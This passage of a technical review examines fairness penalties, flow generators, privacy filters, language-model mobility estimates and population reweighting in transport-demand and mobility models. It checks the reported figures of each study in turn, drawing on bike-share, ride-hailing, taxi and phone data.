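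FairST's penalty removed most of the gap between groups in its original tests, but a similar penalty removed only about a quarter of the gap in a 2026 test on other data. For the original tests, Yan and Howe used 1.6 million dockless bike trips in Seattle, from October 2017 to October 2018, and 1.4 million trips with RideAustin, a non-profit ride-hailing service in Texas. They divided Seattle into one-kilometre squares and Austin into two-kilometre squares, and trained a neural network to predict the next hour's trips from the previous week's.

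In Seattle, they labelled a square as white if more than 65.74% of its residents were white, the share in the whole city. Their main fairness measure is a form of demographic parity:

gap = (predicted trips in white areas / those areas' share of the population) − (the same for other areas)

A gap of 83 means the city would have 83 more trips an hour if everyone cycled as much as the model predicts for residents of white areas than if everyone cycled as much as it predicts for other residents. For comparison, the data contain about 170 trips an hour. The table shows how the gap and the average error changed in Seattle as λ rose.

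| λ | Average error (trips per square per hour) | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.382 | 83.1 |
| 0.02 | 0.379 | 79.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.404 | 10.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.440 | 0.02 |

Removing 87% of the gap raised the error by 6%, and removing nearly all of it raised the error by 15%. In Austin, the gap fell from 76.3 to 0.3 while the error rose by 11%. As Yan and Howe emphasise, FairST closed more than 80% of the gap and was still more accurate than existing models, but those models were already less accurate than FairST's network without the fairness penalty. Adding the penalty raised that network's error, except at very low values of λ.

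The recorded trips in Seattle had a racial gap of 113, so even without a penalty the model predicted a smaller gap than the records contained. The way it measures error may be one reason. A model that minimises the average absolute error is trained towards the median. If a square has a pickup in four hours out of ten, its median is zero, so the best forecast by this measure is no trips. A model can therefore predict no demand in quiet areas even if the records are fair.

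Yan and Howe (2020) base the penalty on the assumption that demand differs between groups because of unequal access, advertising, technology or other social inequities. This is plausible for race but much less so for age, since people over 65 may simply cycle less. A version of the model that penalised gaps by race, age and education together reduced the age gap from 147 to 14 and raised the error by 20%.

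In *Toward Equitable Low-Carbon Mobility*, Zhao and Luo (2026) added a FairST-style penalty, based on income, to a different neural network and predicted demand at newly opened bike stations in New York and Seattle. Compared with the same type of network without the penalty, the fairness gap was 25% smaller in New York and 28% smaller in Seattle, and the prediction error was about 2% lower in both cities. New stations have no past trips, which makes the task harder, and a heavier penalty might have closed more of the gap. Even so, the original 87% reduction is a poor guide to what an operator should expect elsewhere.

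### Equal percentage errors in Chicago

Zhang, Ke and Zhao (2023), in *Travel Demand Forecasting*, object to requiring equal predictions per resident. They argue that richer people are more likely to use ride-hailing, so a forecast that removes the difference may be wrong. They prefer error parity, and they measure errors in percentages because errors counted in rides are naturally larger where there are more rides.

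In Chicago, which areas a ride-hailing model served better depended on whether its errors were measured in rides or percentages. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness-enhancing deep learning for ride-hailing demand prediction*, used 14 months of trips starting in November 2018 and divided part of the city into 175 one-kilometre squares, 73 of which were majority-Black. A standard neural network, Conv-LSTM, was off by an average of 1.8 rides an hour in those 73 squares and 9.6 in the others, so by that measure it served Black areas better. But it underestimated rides in Black areas by an average of 35% and overestimated them elsewhere by 1%. If a company sent only as many cars as the model predicted, roughly a third of riders in Black areas would not get a ride.

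Zheng and colleagues added a penalty that grows with the covariance between the share of an area's residents who are Black and the area's percentage error. They also tried a version that uses the share of people with household incomes below $25,000. They designed a network, SA-Net, that gives more weight to neighbouring squares with similar populations. In the table, positive percentages are underestimates.

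| Model and penalty | Average error (rides per hour) | Black areas | Other areas | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv-LSTM, none | 6.36 | 35.0% | −1.1% | 36.1 |
| Conv-LSTM, race | 6.37 | 5.2% | −3.2% | 8.4 |
| Conv-LSTM, income | 6.30 | −3.0% | −3.2% | 0.2 |
| SA-Net, none | 6.28 | 23.5% | −3.7% | 27.2 |
| SA-Net, race | 6.23 | 12.4% | 1.2% | 11.1 |
| SA-Net, income | 6.26 | 18.2% | −2.5% | 20.7 |

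The penalty on race reduced the racial gap by 77% in one network and 59% in the other, and the average error hardly changed. With Conv-LSTM, the penalty on income reduced the racial gap more than the penalty on race did, probably because Chicago's poor and Black areas overlap on the South Side. With SA-Net, the penalty on income reduced the racial gap much less. Each figure is an average of only three training runs, so part of the difference may be chance.

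Where disadvantages overlap less, reducing one disparity can increase another. Zheng, Wang and Zhao (2021), in *Equality of opportunity in travel behavior prediction with deep neural networks*, found in national and Chicago travel surveys that the quality of travel behaviour predictions differed by race, income, medical condition and region. Zhang and colleagues point out that reducing the racial disparity in that study could increase the income disparity. Their own penalty therefore uses the correlation between accuracy and several characteristics at once. They tested it on ride-hailing trips in Chicago and Austin, labelling areas as advantaged or disadvantaged on each characteristic. They report that it reduced the disparities while preserving accuracy, and did both better than three earlier penalties.

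The percentage measure in the Chicago study leaves out hours without rides, because including them would mean dividing by zero. This flaw matters most in quiet areas. If a square has one ride in a random half of all hours and none in the rest, a forecast of 0.5 rides an hour gets the total right but is 50% too low in the hours the measure includes. The model would have to predict one ride every hour, twice the recorded total, to get an error of zero. Some of the 35% underestimate may come from this rule, depending on how many of the Black areas were that quiet.

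A simpler remedy may be available in Chicago. The older ARIMA method had an average error of 1.36 rides an hour in Black areas, compared with 1.81 for Conv-LSTM and 1.69 for SA-Net. The neural networks were more accurate overall only because they did better in the other squares. If an operator used ARIMA in the 73 Black squares and SA-Net in the other 102, the overall error would be

(73 × 1.36 + 102 × 9.56) / 175 = 6.14

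which is lower than for any single model in the study, with or without a penalty. The operator would have to choose the method for each area from earlier data, and the study does not give ARIMA's percentage errors, so the gap by that measure might remain.

A penalty also gives a public agency little control over the result, because a value such as λ = 0.5 has no obvious meaning to a planner. Drexel University's *Ethical AI Aims to Make Transportation Planning Work for Every Community* describes an alternative by Zhiwei Chen and colleagues, who predicted choices such as whether a person drives or takes public transport. In their method, the agency sets the largest accuracy gap it will accept between groups, and the model must stay within that limit.

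### Choosing sites for new stations

A badly placed bike-share station may stay for years, whereas a truck can make up for a bad forecast by moving bikes the next morning. According to Zhao and Luo, Manhattan's richest fifth of neighbourhoods has 3.6 times as many bike-share stations per resident as its poorest fifth. Their model, FairGIN, estimates demand at a new site from nearby businesses, roads, weather and taxi traffic, and from the records of similar stations. To prepare it for sites without a history, they repeatedly hid the past trips of 15% of existing stations during training.

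In New York, FairGIN was trained on 746 stations that were active before 2021 and tested on 312 that opened later. Stations were grouped by whether their census tract's income was above or below the city median, and the gap between the groups was measured in predicted demand per resident, as in Yan and Howe's work. FairGIN had a gap of 1.14 and an average error of 2.23, compared with 1.71 and 3.73 for the network with the FairST-style penalty.

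It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from FairGIN's own fairness penalty, because the paper's results are inconsistent. Depending on which of its figures are used, the penalty reduced the gap by 29%, 33% or 41%, and either raised or lowered the error. Hiding past trips during training may have helped as much, since the gap was 64% larger without that step.

Zhao and Luo then used the forecasts to choose sites. When they ranked New York's candidate sites by predicted demand, low-income areas had 52% of the candidates but only 20% of the top ten. Adding 0.2 to the score of every low-income site raised the low-income share of the top ten to 60%. In Seattle, that share rose from 18% to 58%.

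They also report that the low-income sites chosen with the bonus had higher predicted demand (2.47) than those chosen by demand alone (1.84), and conclude that the bonus did not sacrifice efficiency. These figures cannot both be right if the two rankings used the same forecasts. A fixed bonus does not change the order of the low-income sites, so ranking by demand alone already picks those with the highest predicted demand, and the bonus can only add sites with lower predicted demand.

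The right size of the bonus also varies. In a smaller test with 16 stations, ten of them labelled low-income, ranking by demand alone put six low-income stations in the top ten. Adding the same bonus of 0.2 raised that to ten. An agency would have to decide what share of low-income stations it wants and adjust the bonus to reach it.

FairGIN was also much less accurate for low-income stations in the smaller test, with an average error of 1.11 compared with 0.34 for high-income ones. Five of the ten low-income stations had no census income figure, so their label is doubtful. The other five had an average error of 0.64, still nearly twice that of the high-income stations. A penalty on predicted demand per resident does not ensure equal accuracy across income groups.

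### Needs that a fair forecast can miss

By the third month of the earlier example, a model that predicts 69 riders in area A and 3 in area B is exactly right, so it satisfies error parity, but 97 of the 100 people who want to cycle in B do not get a ride. Equal predictions per resident would help B more. Each area would get 50 bikes and have 25 riders, but 75 people in each would still go without, and the forecast would not show that the city has too few bikes. An equal share may also be too small for an area where few households own a car.

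Planners can reply that service need not follow the forecast. A city can set a service floor, a minimum number of vehicles that an operator must keep in each area whatever the model predicts. A floor of 40 bikes in B would have kept ridership there at 16 a day. Zhao and Luo's bonus is weaker because it favours low-income areas without guaranteeing them a minimum.

A floor has an advantage over a penalty because it doesn't alter the forecast. When a penalised model predicts nine rides, an operator cannot tell whether to expect nine customers or six. With a floor, the forecast still estimates ridership, so the city can see how much ridership its policy gives up. In the example, equal shares would reduce the total from 72 riders a day to 50. A floor also produces evidence about demand. If the bikes in B stand idle even after residents have had time to get used to them, demand there may really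 be low.

Surveys can measure unmet demand more directly by asking a random sample of residents which trips they gave up or made some other way. The answers will be rough, since people can easily say they would cycle when they wouldn't. Ordinary travel surveys, such as the one Chen and colleagues used, record the trips people made, so they would need extra questions. An operator might instead count the times someone opens its app and finds no bike, but that count leaves out people who have stopped looking. In the third month, 83 people look for a bike in A and 69 find one, while 17 look in B and 3 find one. The app would record 14 failed searches a day in each area, whereas a survey of residents would find 31 people without a ride in A and 97 in B.

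## Artificial movement data

Planners who lack good trip records can generate artificial ones with a model. A city may have no data for some neighbourhoods, a company may refuse to share its data, or publishing real traces may put people's privacy at risk. Artificial data can help in these cases, but they do not necessarily remove the bias in the records they are generated from.

Suppose residents of a poor neighbourhood make 100 trips a day to a hospital, but phone data, scaled up to the full population, show only 60. A generator trained on phone data from similar neighbourhoods will predict about 60. If its developers test it on phone data they held back, it will appear accurate, while a generator that correctly predicted 100 would appear to be 67% too high. Developers can detect the bias only by comparing the predictions with a record of movement that does not share it, such as a household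 survey or a count of passengers.

### From the gravity model to Deep Gravity

The gravity model is the simplest generator of flows, and in Bangladesh it replaced very sparse phone data fairly well for national outbreak forecasts. One common version takes the number of trips leaving area i as given and divides them among the possible destinations. The share that goes to area j is

p_ij = e^(s_ij) / Σ_k e^(s_ik), where s_ij = β log P_j − γ log r_ij

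As before, P_j is the destination's population, r_ij is the distance, and the modeller fits β and γ to recorded flows.

Deep Gravity, which Filippo Simini and colleagues published in 2021, keeps the first formula but calculates the score s_ij with a neural network. *A Framework for Measuring and Benchmarking Fairness of Generative Crowd-Flow Models* (He, Sheera and colleagues, 2025) gives the model 18 features of each area besides population and distance. These features include the amount of land used for housing or shops, the length of roads, and the number of clinics, schools and restaurants.

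The network can learn that a small district with a hospital attracts more visitors than its population suggests. It can also learn that phone records contain few trips to certain kinds of neighbourhood, whether because few people go there or because the panel doesn't include the phones of those who do. The 18 features are another source of bias, because they come from OpenStreetMap, whose volunteers may have mapped poor areas less fully.

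### FairMobi-Net

Most pairs of census tracts have no recorded trips between them, which makes it hard to fit one model to all pairs. *FairMobi-Net* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) first predicts whether a pair has any trips (1 or 0), then estimates how many there would be if there were any. It multiplies the two results, so an estimate of six trips stays at six or becomes zero.

The training objective includes a fairness penalty. The researchers ranked the pairs of tracts by the difference in median household income and formed three groups: the 20% of pairs with the smallest difference, the next 30%, and the remaining 50%. For each group p, they calculated S_p, the share of predictions whose error is close to the average error for all pairs. The penalty, which they call PDP, grows with the differences between groups:

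PDP = Σ w_pq × |S_p − S_q|

The weight w_pq is the total number of predictions divided by the number in groups p and q combined, so differences between small groups count for more. If the shares are 80%, 75% and 70%, and each pair of groups counts once, PDP is 2 × 0.05 + 1.43 × 0.10 + 1.25 × 0.05 = 0.31.

The researchers tested FairMobi-Net on phone data from four US areas, taken from Cuebiq's Spectus platform. They compared it with Deep Gravity and with a version of FairMobi-Net that had no penalty.

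| Area | PDP, Deep Gravity | PDP, no penalty | PDP, with penalty | Change in average error from adding the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.607 | 0.528 | 0.118 | −13% |
| Harris County (Houston) | 0.272 | 0.150 | 0.082 | −5% |
| King County (Seattle) | 0.196 | 0.163 | 0.137 | −11% |
| Suffolk County, New York | 0.198 | 0.160 | 0.081 | −14% |

The large improvement in Atlanta is misleading. Deep Gravity's predictions there had a correlation of 0.005 with the recorded flows, compared with 0.76 to 0.78 in the other areas, so it had learned almost nothing. FairMobi-Net without the penalty did little better in Atlanta, at 0.12. In the other three areas, the penalty reduced PDP by between 16% and 49%.

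A penalty normally reduces accuracy somewhat, but here the error fell in every area. This may be partly because the researchers tried penalty weights between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.1 and kept the one with the lowest PDP. If results vary between training runs, the best of about ten runs will tend to look better than a single run without the penalty.

PDP is also a weak measure of fairness. Two poor tracts differ little in income, as do two rich ones, so both pairs tend to fall in the same group. A model could be accurate for trips between rich tracts and badly wrong for trips between poor ones and still have a PDP of zero. The experiment therefore did not test the concern that motivated it, that models underestimate travel between areas with vulnerable residents. A high S_p also means only that a model's errors are typical, not that its predictions are accurate. If 60% of the errors in each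 of two groups are close to the average, PDP stays the same even if the other 40% are tiny in one group and huge in the other.

Liu and colleagues checked the predictions against a fifth of the Spectus flows, held out from training. They cite earlier studies as proof that the panel is representative, but they did not compare the predictions with any other record. The test shows that FairMobi-Net reproduces the panel's flows, including any errors in them, better than Deep Gravity does.

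### Accuracy and fairness in New York taxi trips

Wang, McFarland and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Fairness of Generative Mobility Models*, compared four generators on more than 35 million New York taxi records from April to June 2016. They measured accuracy by the common part of commuters (CPC):

CPC = 2 × Σ min(predicted, recorded) / (Σ predicted + Σ recorded)

If 80 people go to one place and 20 to another, and the model predicts 60 and 40, the overlap is 80 trips and the CPC is 0.8.

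To assess fairness, they used the CDC's social vulnerability index, which combines census data on income, households, ethnicity, housing and transport. They compared the distribution of CPC among trips between the least vulnerable areas with the distribution among trips between the most vulnerable, and measured the difference using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two distributions are identical.

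| | Gravity | Radiation | Non-linear gravity | Deep Gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average CPC | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Divergence, overall vulnerability | 0.60 | 0.97 | 3.34 | 4.10 |
| Divergence, race and ethnicity | 0.70 | 0.92 | 7.86 | 8.22 |

Deep Gravity was the most accurate model but also the least equal. The researchers suspect that OpenStreetMap's limited coverage of poor neighbourhoods causes this. That can explain only a small part of the difference, because non-linear gravity is the same neural network without the map features, and its divergence is already 3.34.

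The divergence may also exaggerate the contrast between models. If CPC is normally distributed in both groups with the same standard deviation s, and the averages differ by d, the divergence is d² / (2s²). If d is 0.05, the divergence is 0.5 when s is 0.05 and 3.1 when s is 0.02. A model whose accuracy varies less within each group therefore looks less fair, even if the difference between the averages is the same. The figures do not show which group a model predicted more accurately.

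These models were checked only against the taxi data. Where few people can afford taxis, the recorded flows are small and erratic, which could make any flexible model less accurate.

### Training generators on deliberately biased flows

He and colleagues measured how generators pass on bias by adding a known amount of it to the training data. They used SafeGraph's flows between census tracts in New York State and Washington State for one week in June 2019. For each origin, they ranked the destinations by social vulnerability and gave each a position c between 0 and 1, based on cumulative population. They then multiplied each flow by an S-shaped factor, which in its standard form is

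b = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(c − 0.5)))

and rescaled the flows so that the number of trips leaving each tract did not change. Suppose 100 people travel to a place at position 0.1 and 100 to a place at 0.9. With α = 5, the altered data show 24 trips to the first and 176 to the second. With α = 20, the first flow all but disappears. Reversing the ranking favours the less vulnerable destinations instead. In another version, the researchers ranked destinations by how much their vulnerability differed from that of the origin.

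The researchers trained each model separately on every altered dataset and tested it on unaltered flows from other parts of the state. To measure fairness, they divided the pairs of tracts into 100 groups by the vulnerability of the origin and the destination, and calculated how unequal the groups' CPC values were. With two groups and CPC values of 0.4 and 0.2, this score would be about 0.06. It would be the same for 0.04 and 0.02, so a nearly useless model can get the same fairness score as a good one.

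Even with unaltered training data, the non-linear gravity model in New York was most accurate for trips between the least vulnerable tracts and least accurate for trips between the most vulnerable. Adding trips to vulnerable destinations made the model fairer but less accurate, and adding trips to less vulnerable destinations had the opposite effect.

He and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between accuracy and fairness. But a model trained on distorted flows would not normally predict undistorted flows better than one trained on undistorted flows. The average CPC with unaltered data was only 0.28, so the pattern may result from a poor fit in this one case. In Washington, the most accurate model, Deep Gravity, was also the fairest.

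The next table shows how much each model's scores varied across the altered datasets in Washington. A small range means the added bias had little effect on the output.

| | Gravity | Deep Gravity | Non-linear gravity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of CPC, α = 5 | 0.042 | 0.072 | 0.083 |
| Range of CPC, α = 20 | 0.081 | 0.109 | 0.102 |
| Range of unfairness, α = 5 | 0.0007 | 0.0016 | 0.0046 |
| Range of unfairness, α = 20 | 0.0015 | 0.0038 | 0.0072 |

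The gravity model was the least affected, and it was generally the most stable in New York too, although the fairness of its overestimates there varied a great deal. It is stable because it has only a few parameters and no input that distinguishes a vulnerable area from any other of the same size and distance. For the same reason, correcting the training data would have little effect on it. Deep Gravity was steadier than non-linear gravity in most comparisons, probably because its map features stayed the same while the flows changed.

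The added bias was much stronger than the biases that auditors have measured. Even with α = 5, a trip to a place at position 0.9 is more than seven times as likely to remain in the data as a trip to a place at 0.1. In the North Carolina audit, coverage differed about twofold between the best- and worst-covered groups of polling places. The experiment also altered only the destinations of trips. A panel with too few residents of poor tracts would record too few trips leaving those tracts, but the experiment held the number of trips leaving each tract fixed.

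The test flows also come from SafeGraph, and the researchers acknowledge that the flows may be biased. Because the researchers added the extra bias themselves, they could observe its effect on the output without knowing people's true movements, but this design can't show how much of SafeGraph's original bias the models reproduced.

### Disguising traces to protect privacy

A privacy filter replaces a real trace with an altered one that should be hard to link to its owner but still useful for research. In *Analysing Fairness of Privacy-Utility Mobility Models*, Zhan, Haddadi and Mashhadi (2023) asked whether two such filters protect everyone equally. They used traces from 184 volunteers around Lausanne and Geneva and from 182 people in Geolife, a Microsoft Research Asia dataset.

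The first filter, TrajGAN, trains two neural networks against each other. One generates artificial traces and the other tries to distinguish them from real ones. The second, Mo-PAE, converts a trace into numbers that should help one network predict the person's next location but prevent another from identifying the person. A filter's privacy gain reflects how much harder it makes identification, and its loss of usefulness reflects how much it worsens the predictions.

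To find people who should receive equal treatment, the researchers compared heat maps of where they went, using structural similarity. They also compared four kinds of entropy, which describe how visits are spread over places, how irregular the coordinates are over time, how irregular the heat map is, and how predictable the order of visits is. Two people counted as similar if they matched by at least 80%, and as unequally treated if their outcomes differed by more than 20%. The table shows the share of unequally treated pairs among people who were similar on all the measures.

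| | Swiss volunteers | Geolife |
|---|---|---|
| Identification from original traces | 6% | 63% |
| Prediction from original traces | 1% | 58% |
| Privacy gain, Mo-PAE | 84% | 89% |
| Privacy gain, TrajGAN | 43% | 78% |
| Loss of usefulness, Mo-PAE | 32% | 66% |
| Loss of usefulness, TrajGAN | 28% | 72% |

Two people who move in nearly the same way can therefore get very different protection. But the percentages are consistent with totals of only 155 similar pairs in Switzerland and 64 in Geolife. The 20% difference rule is also strict when gains are small. For example, filtering might reduce how often an attacker can identify one person from their traces from 95% to 85% of the time, and another person from 93% to 88%. If the gain is the drop in this rate, it is 10 points for the first person and 5 for the second, so the pair counts as unequally treated even though the two people remain about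 equally exposed.

The definition of similarity also matters greatly. Using k-means clustering to group similar people reduced TrajGAN's share of unequal losses of usefulness in Geolife from 72% to 2%.

The Swiss data include age, gender and employment, so the researchers could also compare groups. They scored each group against the largest one in its category and treated anything below 80% as unfair. Women scored at least 90% on every measure. Mo-PAE's privacy gain fell below 80% for volunteers under 21 (46%) and over 39 (76%), but those groups had only five and nine people, respectively. All of TrajGAN's scores were above 80%.

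It is unclear whether the youngest and oldest volunteers gained less privacy than the reference group. The printed formula divides the advantaged group's result by the disadvantaged group's, so a score of 46% would mean that people under 21 gained more than twice as much privacy as the reference group. All 48 scores in the comparison are below 100%, which suggests that the researchers instead divided the smaller figure by the larger one each time. If so, the scores show the size of each gap but not which group gained less privacy.

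These tests compared the filters' output only with the volunteers' own traces. This comparison can detect unequal privacy, but it cannot establish whether the filtered data represent a city's population. A filter cannot add people who were never in the data, and if it damages some traces more than others, it adds another distortion.

### Language models without any traces

A language model can use what it learned from text to estimate how people in a neighbourhood move, without any local phone data. *Do LLMs Know Your Neighborhood?* by Abrar, Awasthi and colleagues (2026), which is also the last study in Abrar's dissertation, tested such estimates in Atlanta, Los Angeles, Miami and San Francisco. It compared them with a year of Cuebiq data from 2021, covering 976,652 devices in 8,756 block groups.

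The researchers calculated eight measures of movement for each block group, such as the typical distance of people's stops from the centre of their activity. For each measure, they divided a metropolitan area's block groups into three equal classes: low, middle and high. The prompt included the metropolitan area's name, the measure's definition and the boundaries between the classes, along with the block group's income, racial make-up, age structure, education, car ownership, density, streets, public transport and land use. The model then had to pick a class, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

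The study tested models from eight families: Claude, GPT, GPT-OSS, Gemini, Gemma, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama. For comparison, it also trained conventional models, such as random forests, on the same characteristics and the known classes of other block groups. The table gives the average accuracy across the four areas.

| Measure | Best language model | Best trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the area people move in | 51.0% | 67.1% |
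| Largest distance between two stops | 49.5% | 65.3% |
| Typical distance of stops from the centre of activity | 48.4% | 67.0% |
| How evenly people divide time between places | 39.4% | 48.0% |
| Variety of routes | 34.2% | 52.7% |
| All eight measures | 43.5% | 58.0% |

Google's Gemma3-27B was the best language model in 20 of the 32 combinations of city and measure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was best at predicting how irregular people's days were, with GPT-5.1 second in three of the four cities. GPT-OSS-20B or Qwen3-30B-A3B did best on variety of routes, but hardly better than guessing. These models all date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

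In a separate prompt, the researchers asked Gemma whether each characteristic of a block group would raise or lower the measure. They compared its answers with the coefficients of a regression on the phone data for seven measures in each of the four cities, a total of 28 combinations. Gemma's answers linked a larger Black population to less movement in 25 combinations and gave no clear direction in the other three. They linked a larger Asian population to more movement in 25, although the regression coefficient was negative in 27. They linked a larger Hispanic population to more movement in 21 and less in one, while the coefficient was negative in 25.

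Abrar and colleagues emphasise that Gemma singled out Black neighbourhoods as less mobile, but according to the dissertation, this often agreed with the phone data. Gemma's errors were clearer for the other two groups. It got the direction wrong in at least 24 of its 25 clear answers for Asian residents and at least 18 of its 22 for Hispanic residents. For each group, it also gave nearly the same answers across all cities and measures.

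The comparison is somewhat unfair to the language model. A regression coefficient describes the effect of one input, such as the Hispanic share, while holding income, density and the other inputs constant. The prompt did not include this condition, and a relationship can change sign when other inputs are held constant. The directions also came from a separate prompt, so they may not explain the model's choices in the main test.

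Unlike the flow generators, the language models had no access to the phone data used to check them. The check is therefore independent of the models, but bias in the phone data can still affect it. A phone that leaves fewer records tends to show a shorter total distance and a smaller range, even if its owner travels just as much. Den Nijs and colleagues found that neighbourhoods with more poor or Black residents produced fewer location points. Such neighbourhoods may therefore rank low in Cuebiq's data partly because phones recorded less there. The conventional models learned from the same panel, so some of their lead of about 14 points may come from predicting what phones record rather than how people move. The study required at least 60 days of data per person and 20 devices per block group, which reduces but does not remove this problem.

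Wu and Wang found race and gender stereotypes in the guesses OpenAI's model made about individuals, and the same stereotypes appeared in guesses by Gemini and Claude.

### Artificial bicycle trips for older riders

A bike-share operator logs every ride, so its records are a better check on generated trips than a phone panel's. *Towards Inclusive Mobility Modeling* (Wang, He and Zhou, 2026) uses 1.5 million Citi Bike trips in Jersey City from 2016 to 2020, when the public data still included riders' birth years. People aged 65 or over made 0.9% of the trips and those aged 18 to 35 made 51%.

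The researchers trained two kinds of generator separately on older riders, young riders, and all riders. The simpler one, a Markov chain, picks each destination according to how often riders went there from the current station. The other is Qwen3-4B, a small language model fine-tuned on sequences of station numbers. The table compares the generated trips with those of real older riders. The radius of gyration measures how widely a trajectory's stops are spread.

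| Training data | Trip length, Markov chain | Radius of gyration, Markov chain | Trip length, language model | Radius of gyration, language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older riders | −2.0% | −22.9% | +18.4% | −5.7% |
| Young riders | +6.3% | +15.6% | −3.7% | −11.6% |
| All riders | +4.5% | +15.0% | −12.5% | −19.2% |

The paper concludes that models trained mostly on younger people misrepresent older ones, but the results in the table are mixed. For trip length, the Markov chain did best when trained on older riders, while the language model did best when trained on young ones. The versions trained on older riders also had an advantage, because the researchers tested them against the same group of trips used to train them.

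The paper's strongest evidence is a difference in entropy, a measure of how varied the stations in a trajectory are. Real older riders had an entropy of 1.82, while the Markov chain trained on everyone produced 4.41, an error of 142%. But a trajectory with n trips cannot have an entropy above log₂ n. The real trajectories averaged 7.2 trips, which limits their average entropy to 2.85. The artificial trajectories were supposed to have the same lengths, so they could not reach 4.41 unless they were much longer or the researchers calculated entropy differently. Either way, the comparison does not show that older people follow a more regular routine.

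The trajectories do not describe individual people, because the researchers linked successive rides on the same bike. A typical "older rider" is probably several people who happened to use that bike. The timing in the language model's data is also uninformative, because the model generated only the order of stations. The researchers assigned the gaps between rides, which averaged ten minutes, while the real average was more than five hours.

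Other generators start from surveys. Gao and Wu describe MobAgent, which uses a language model to extract travel patterns from survey diaries grouped by traits such as age, income and occupation. MobAgent then generates a day's activities for a person with a given profile and fits the trips to the road network. Surveys can include people without smartphones, so this approach can avoid the access bias of phone data. It still has the survey's errors, such as forgotten short trips, and a developer would need another source, such as ticket counts or a second survey, to find them.

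## Reweighting phone data to match the population

Weighting changes how much each person or trip counts so that each group's share of the data matches its share of the population. It keeps the real records, whereas generators fill gaps in movement data with artificial trips. Schlosser and colleagues did something similar to weighting when they resampled trips by spending group. Most weighting schemes start from where people live, and some add income, age or behaviour.

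### Simple weights and post-stratification

The simplest weight is an area's population divided by the number of its residents in the data. *Mobile Phone Application Data for Activity Plan Generation* (2024) uses this method for app users in Sweden and then adjusts the weights to match the number of employed people in each zone. Suppose a zone has 1,000 adults and 50 of them are in the data, so each user counts as 20 people. If 600 of the adults have jobs but 40 of the 50 users appear to have jobs, each worker's weight falls to 600 / 40 = 15 and each other user's weight rises to 400 / 10 = 40. If the weights must match several sets of totals, an analyst adjusts them to each set in turn and repeats the process until they fit every set, a procedure called iterative proportional fitting.

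Post-stratification averages the groups' estimates by population:

corrected average = Σ(N_j × estimate_j) / ΣN_j

where N_j is the number of people in group j. Suppose a city has 400,000 rich residents and 600,000 others. A phone operator's data include 20 rich users, whose movements have an average range of 30 km, and 80 others, with an average of 20 km. The raw average is (20 × 30 + 80 × 20) / 100 = 22 km. The corrected average is

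(400,000 × 30 + 600,000 × 20) / 1,000,000 = 24 km

Weighting each rich user by 2 and every other user by 0.75 gives the same answer. The raw figure was too low because the data under-represented the people who travel farthest.

### Who was in Santiago's call records

*Correcting socioeconomic bias in mobile phone mobility estimates*, by Leo Ferres and Laetitia Gauvin, applies a more elaborate version to call detail records from Santiago, Chile. The records cover May to July 2016 and come from Movistar, which had about 32% of the Chilean market. Chile had 127 mobile subscriptions per 100 people, so few people lacked a phone. The bias came mainly from who chose Movistar and who still made voice calls, since the researchers kept only users who averaged at least one call a day.

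The researchers calculated each user's radius of gyration, a measure of how widely the user travels, and compared the users with the 2017 census. The last column of the table gives the corrected estimates.

| Income group | Share of phone users | Share of census population | Raw average range | Corrected average range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC1 (richest) | 14.4% | 31.1% | 27.4 km | 20.2 km |
| C2 | 23.1% | 15.7% | 25.2 km | 21.9 km |
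| C3 | 26.7% | 25.0% | 24.0 km | 21.5 km |
| D | 30.0% | 23.6% | 23.1 km | 19.6 km |
| E (poorest) | 5.7% | 4.6% | 21.5 km | 14.4 km |
| Everyone | 100% | 100% | 24.2 km | 20.2 km |

The richest group was the most under-represented, the reverse of the usual expectation. In *BiasBuster*, Zeighami and Shahabi (2024) found a milder version of this pattern in raw GPS data from SafeGraph. Richer neighbourhoods had lower coverage in all five US cities, though the correlation between income and coverage ranged from only −0.08 in Houston to −0.39 in Fargo. They suspect that most of the data came from Android phones.

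In Santiago, some of the reversal may come from how the income groups were defined. Movistar assigned its users to groups by salary, while the census shares come from an index of household conditions. If the index places many households in the richest group that Movistar would place in the second, rich people will seem underrepresented even if the operator covers them well. A second analysis in the same study supports this explanation, because when districts were compared using only the census labels, coverage was lower in those with more low-income residents.

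### Steadying the estimates for small groups

Post-stratification needs an estimate for every group, and Ferres and Gauvin divided the population by district, income group and gender into 3,282 cells. An average based on the two or three users in a small cell would be mostly noise. They therefore predicted each cell's value with a multilevel regression:

log(range) = overall level + income group + gender + (income group × gender) + weekday or weekend + month + municipality

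The model treats the effects of Santiago's 47 municipalities as draws from one normal distribution and estimates its spread, τ, from the data. As a result, it pulls a municipality with few users towards the value that the other terms predict. In the simplest case, the weight on a municipality's own data is

n / (n + s² / τ²)

where n is its number of users and s is the standard deviation between users. The study estimated τ at 0.186 on the log scale. If s is 0.7, a municipality with 5 users gets 26% of its estimate from its own data, and one with 200 users gets 93%. The researchers then applied the post-stratification formula with census counts. Political scientists use the same combination, known as multilevel regression and post-stratification, to estimate opinion in each US state from national polls.

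### Why the corrected average fell

The richest group was under-represented and had the largest raw range, so weighting should raise the city's average. Applying the census shares to the raw group averages gives 24.9 km, slightly above the raw average of 24.2 km. The published correction instead lowered the average by 17%, to 20.2 km.

Most of the fall probably comes from a change in the kind of average. The model works with logarithms, and converting a mean of logarithms back to kilometres gives a geometric mean, which is lower than an ordinary mean whenever values vary. For two people with ranges of 10 and 40 km, the ordinary mean is 25 km and the geometric mean is √(10 × 40) = 20 km. If ranges follow a lognormal distribution, the geometric mean is lower by a factor of

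e^(−s² / 2)

With s = 0.6, this alone lowers an average by 16.5%, almost exactly the published shift. An s of 0.6 is plausible because the model's predictions for whole cells were typically off by 0.71 on the log scale.

The income mix barely affected the overall average. The five corrected estimates average 20.4 km whether they are weighted by each income group's share of phone users or by its share of the census population. The correction also lowered the estimates in all five income groups and in 46 of the 47 municipalities, whereas a change of mix should raise some and lower others. Ferres and Gauvin acknowledge that their comparison combines reweighting with the conversion from logarithms, but in their summary they still present the 17% as a correction of sampling bias. Multiplying each cell's estimate by e^(s² / 2) before averaging would have separated the two effects.

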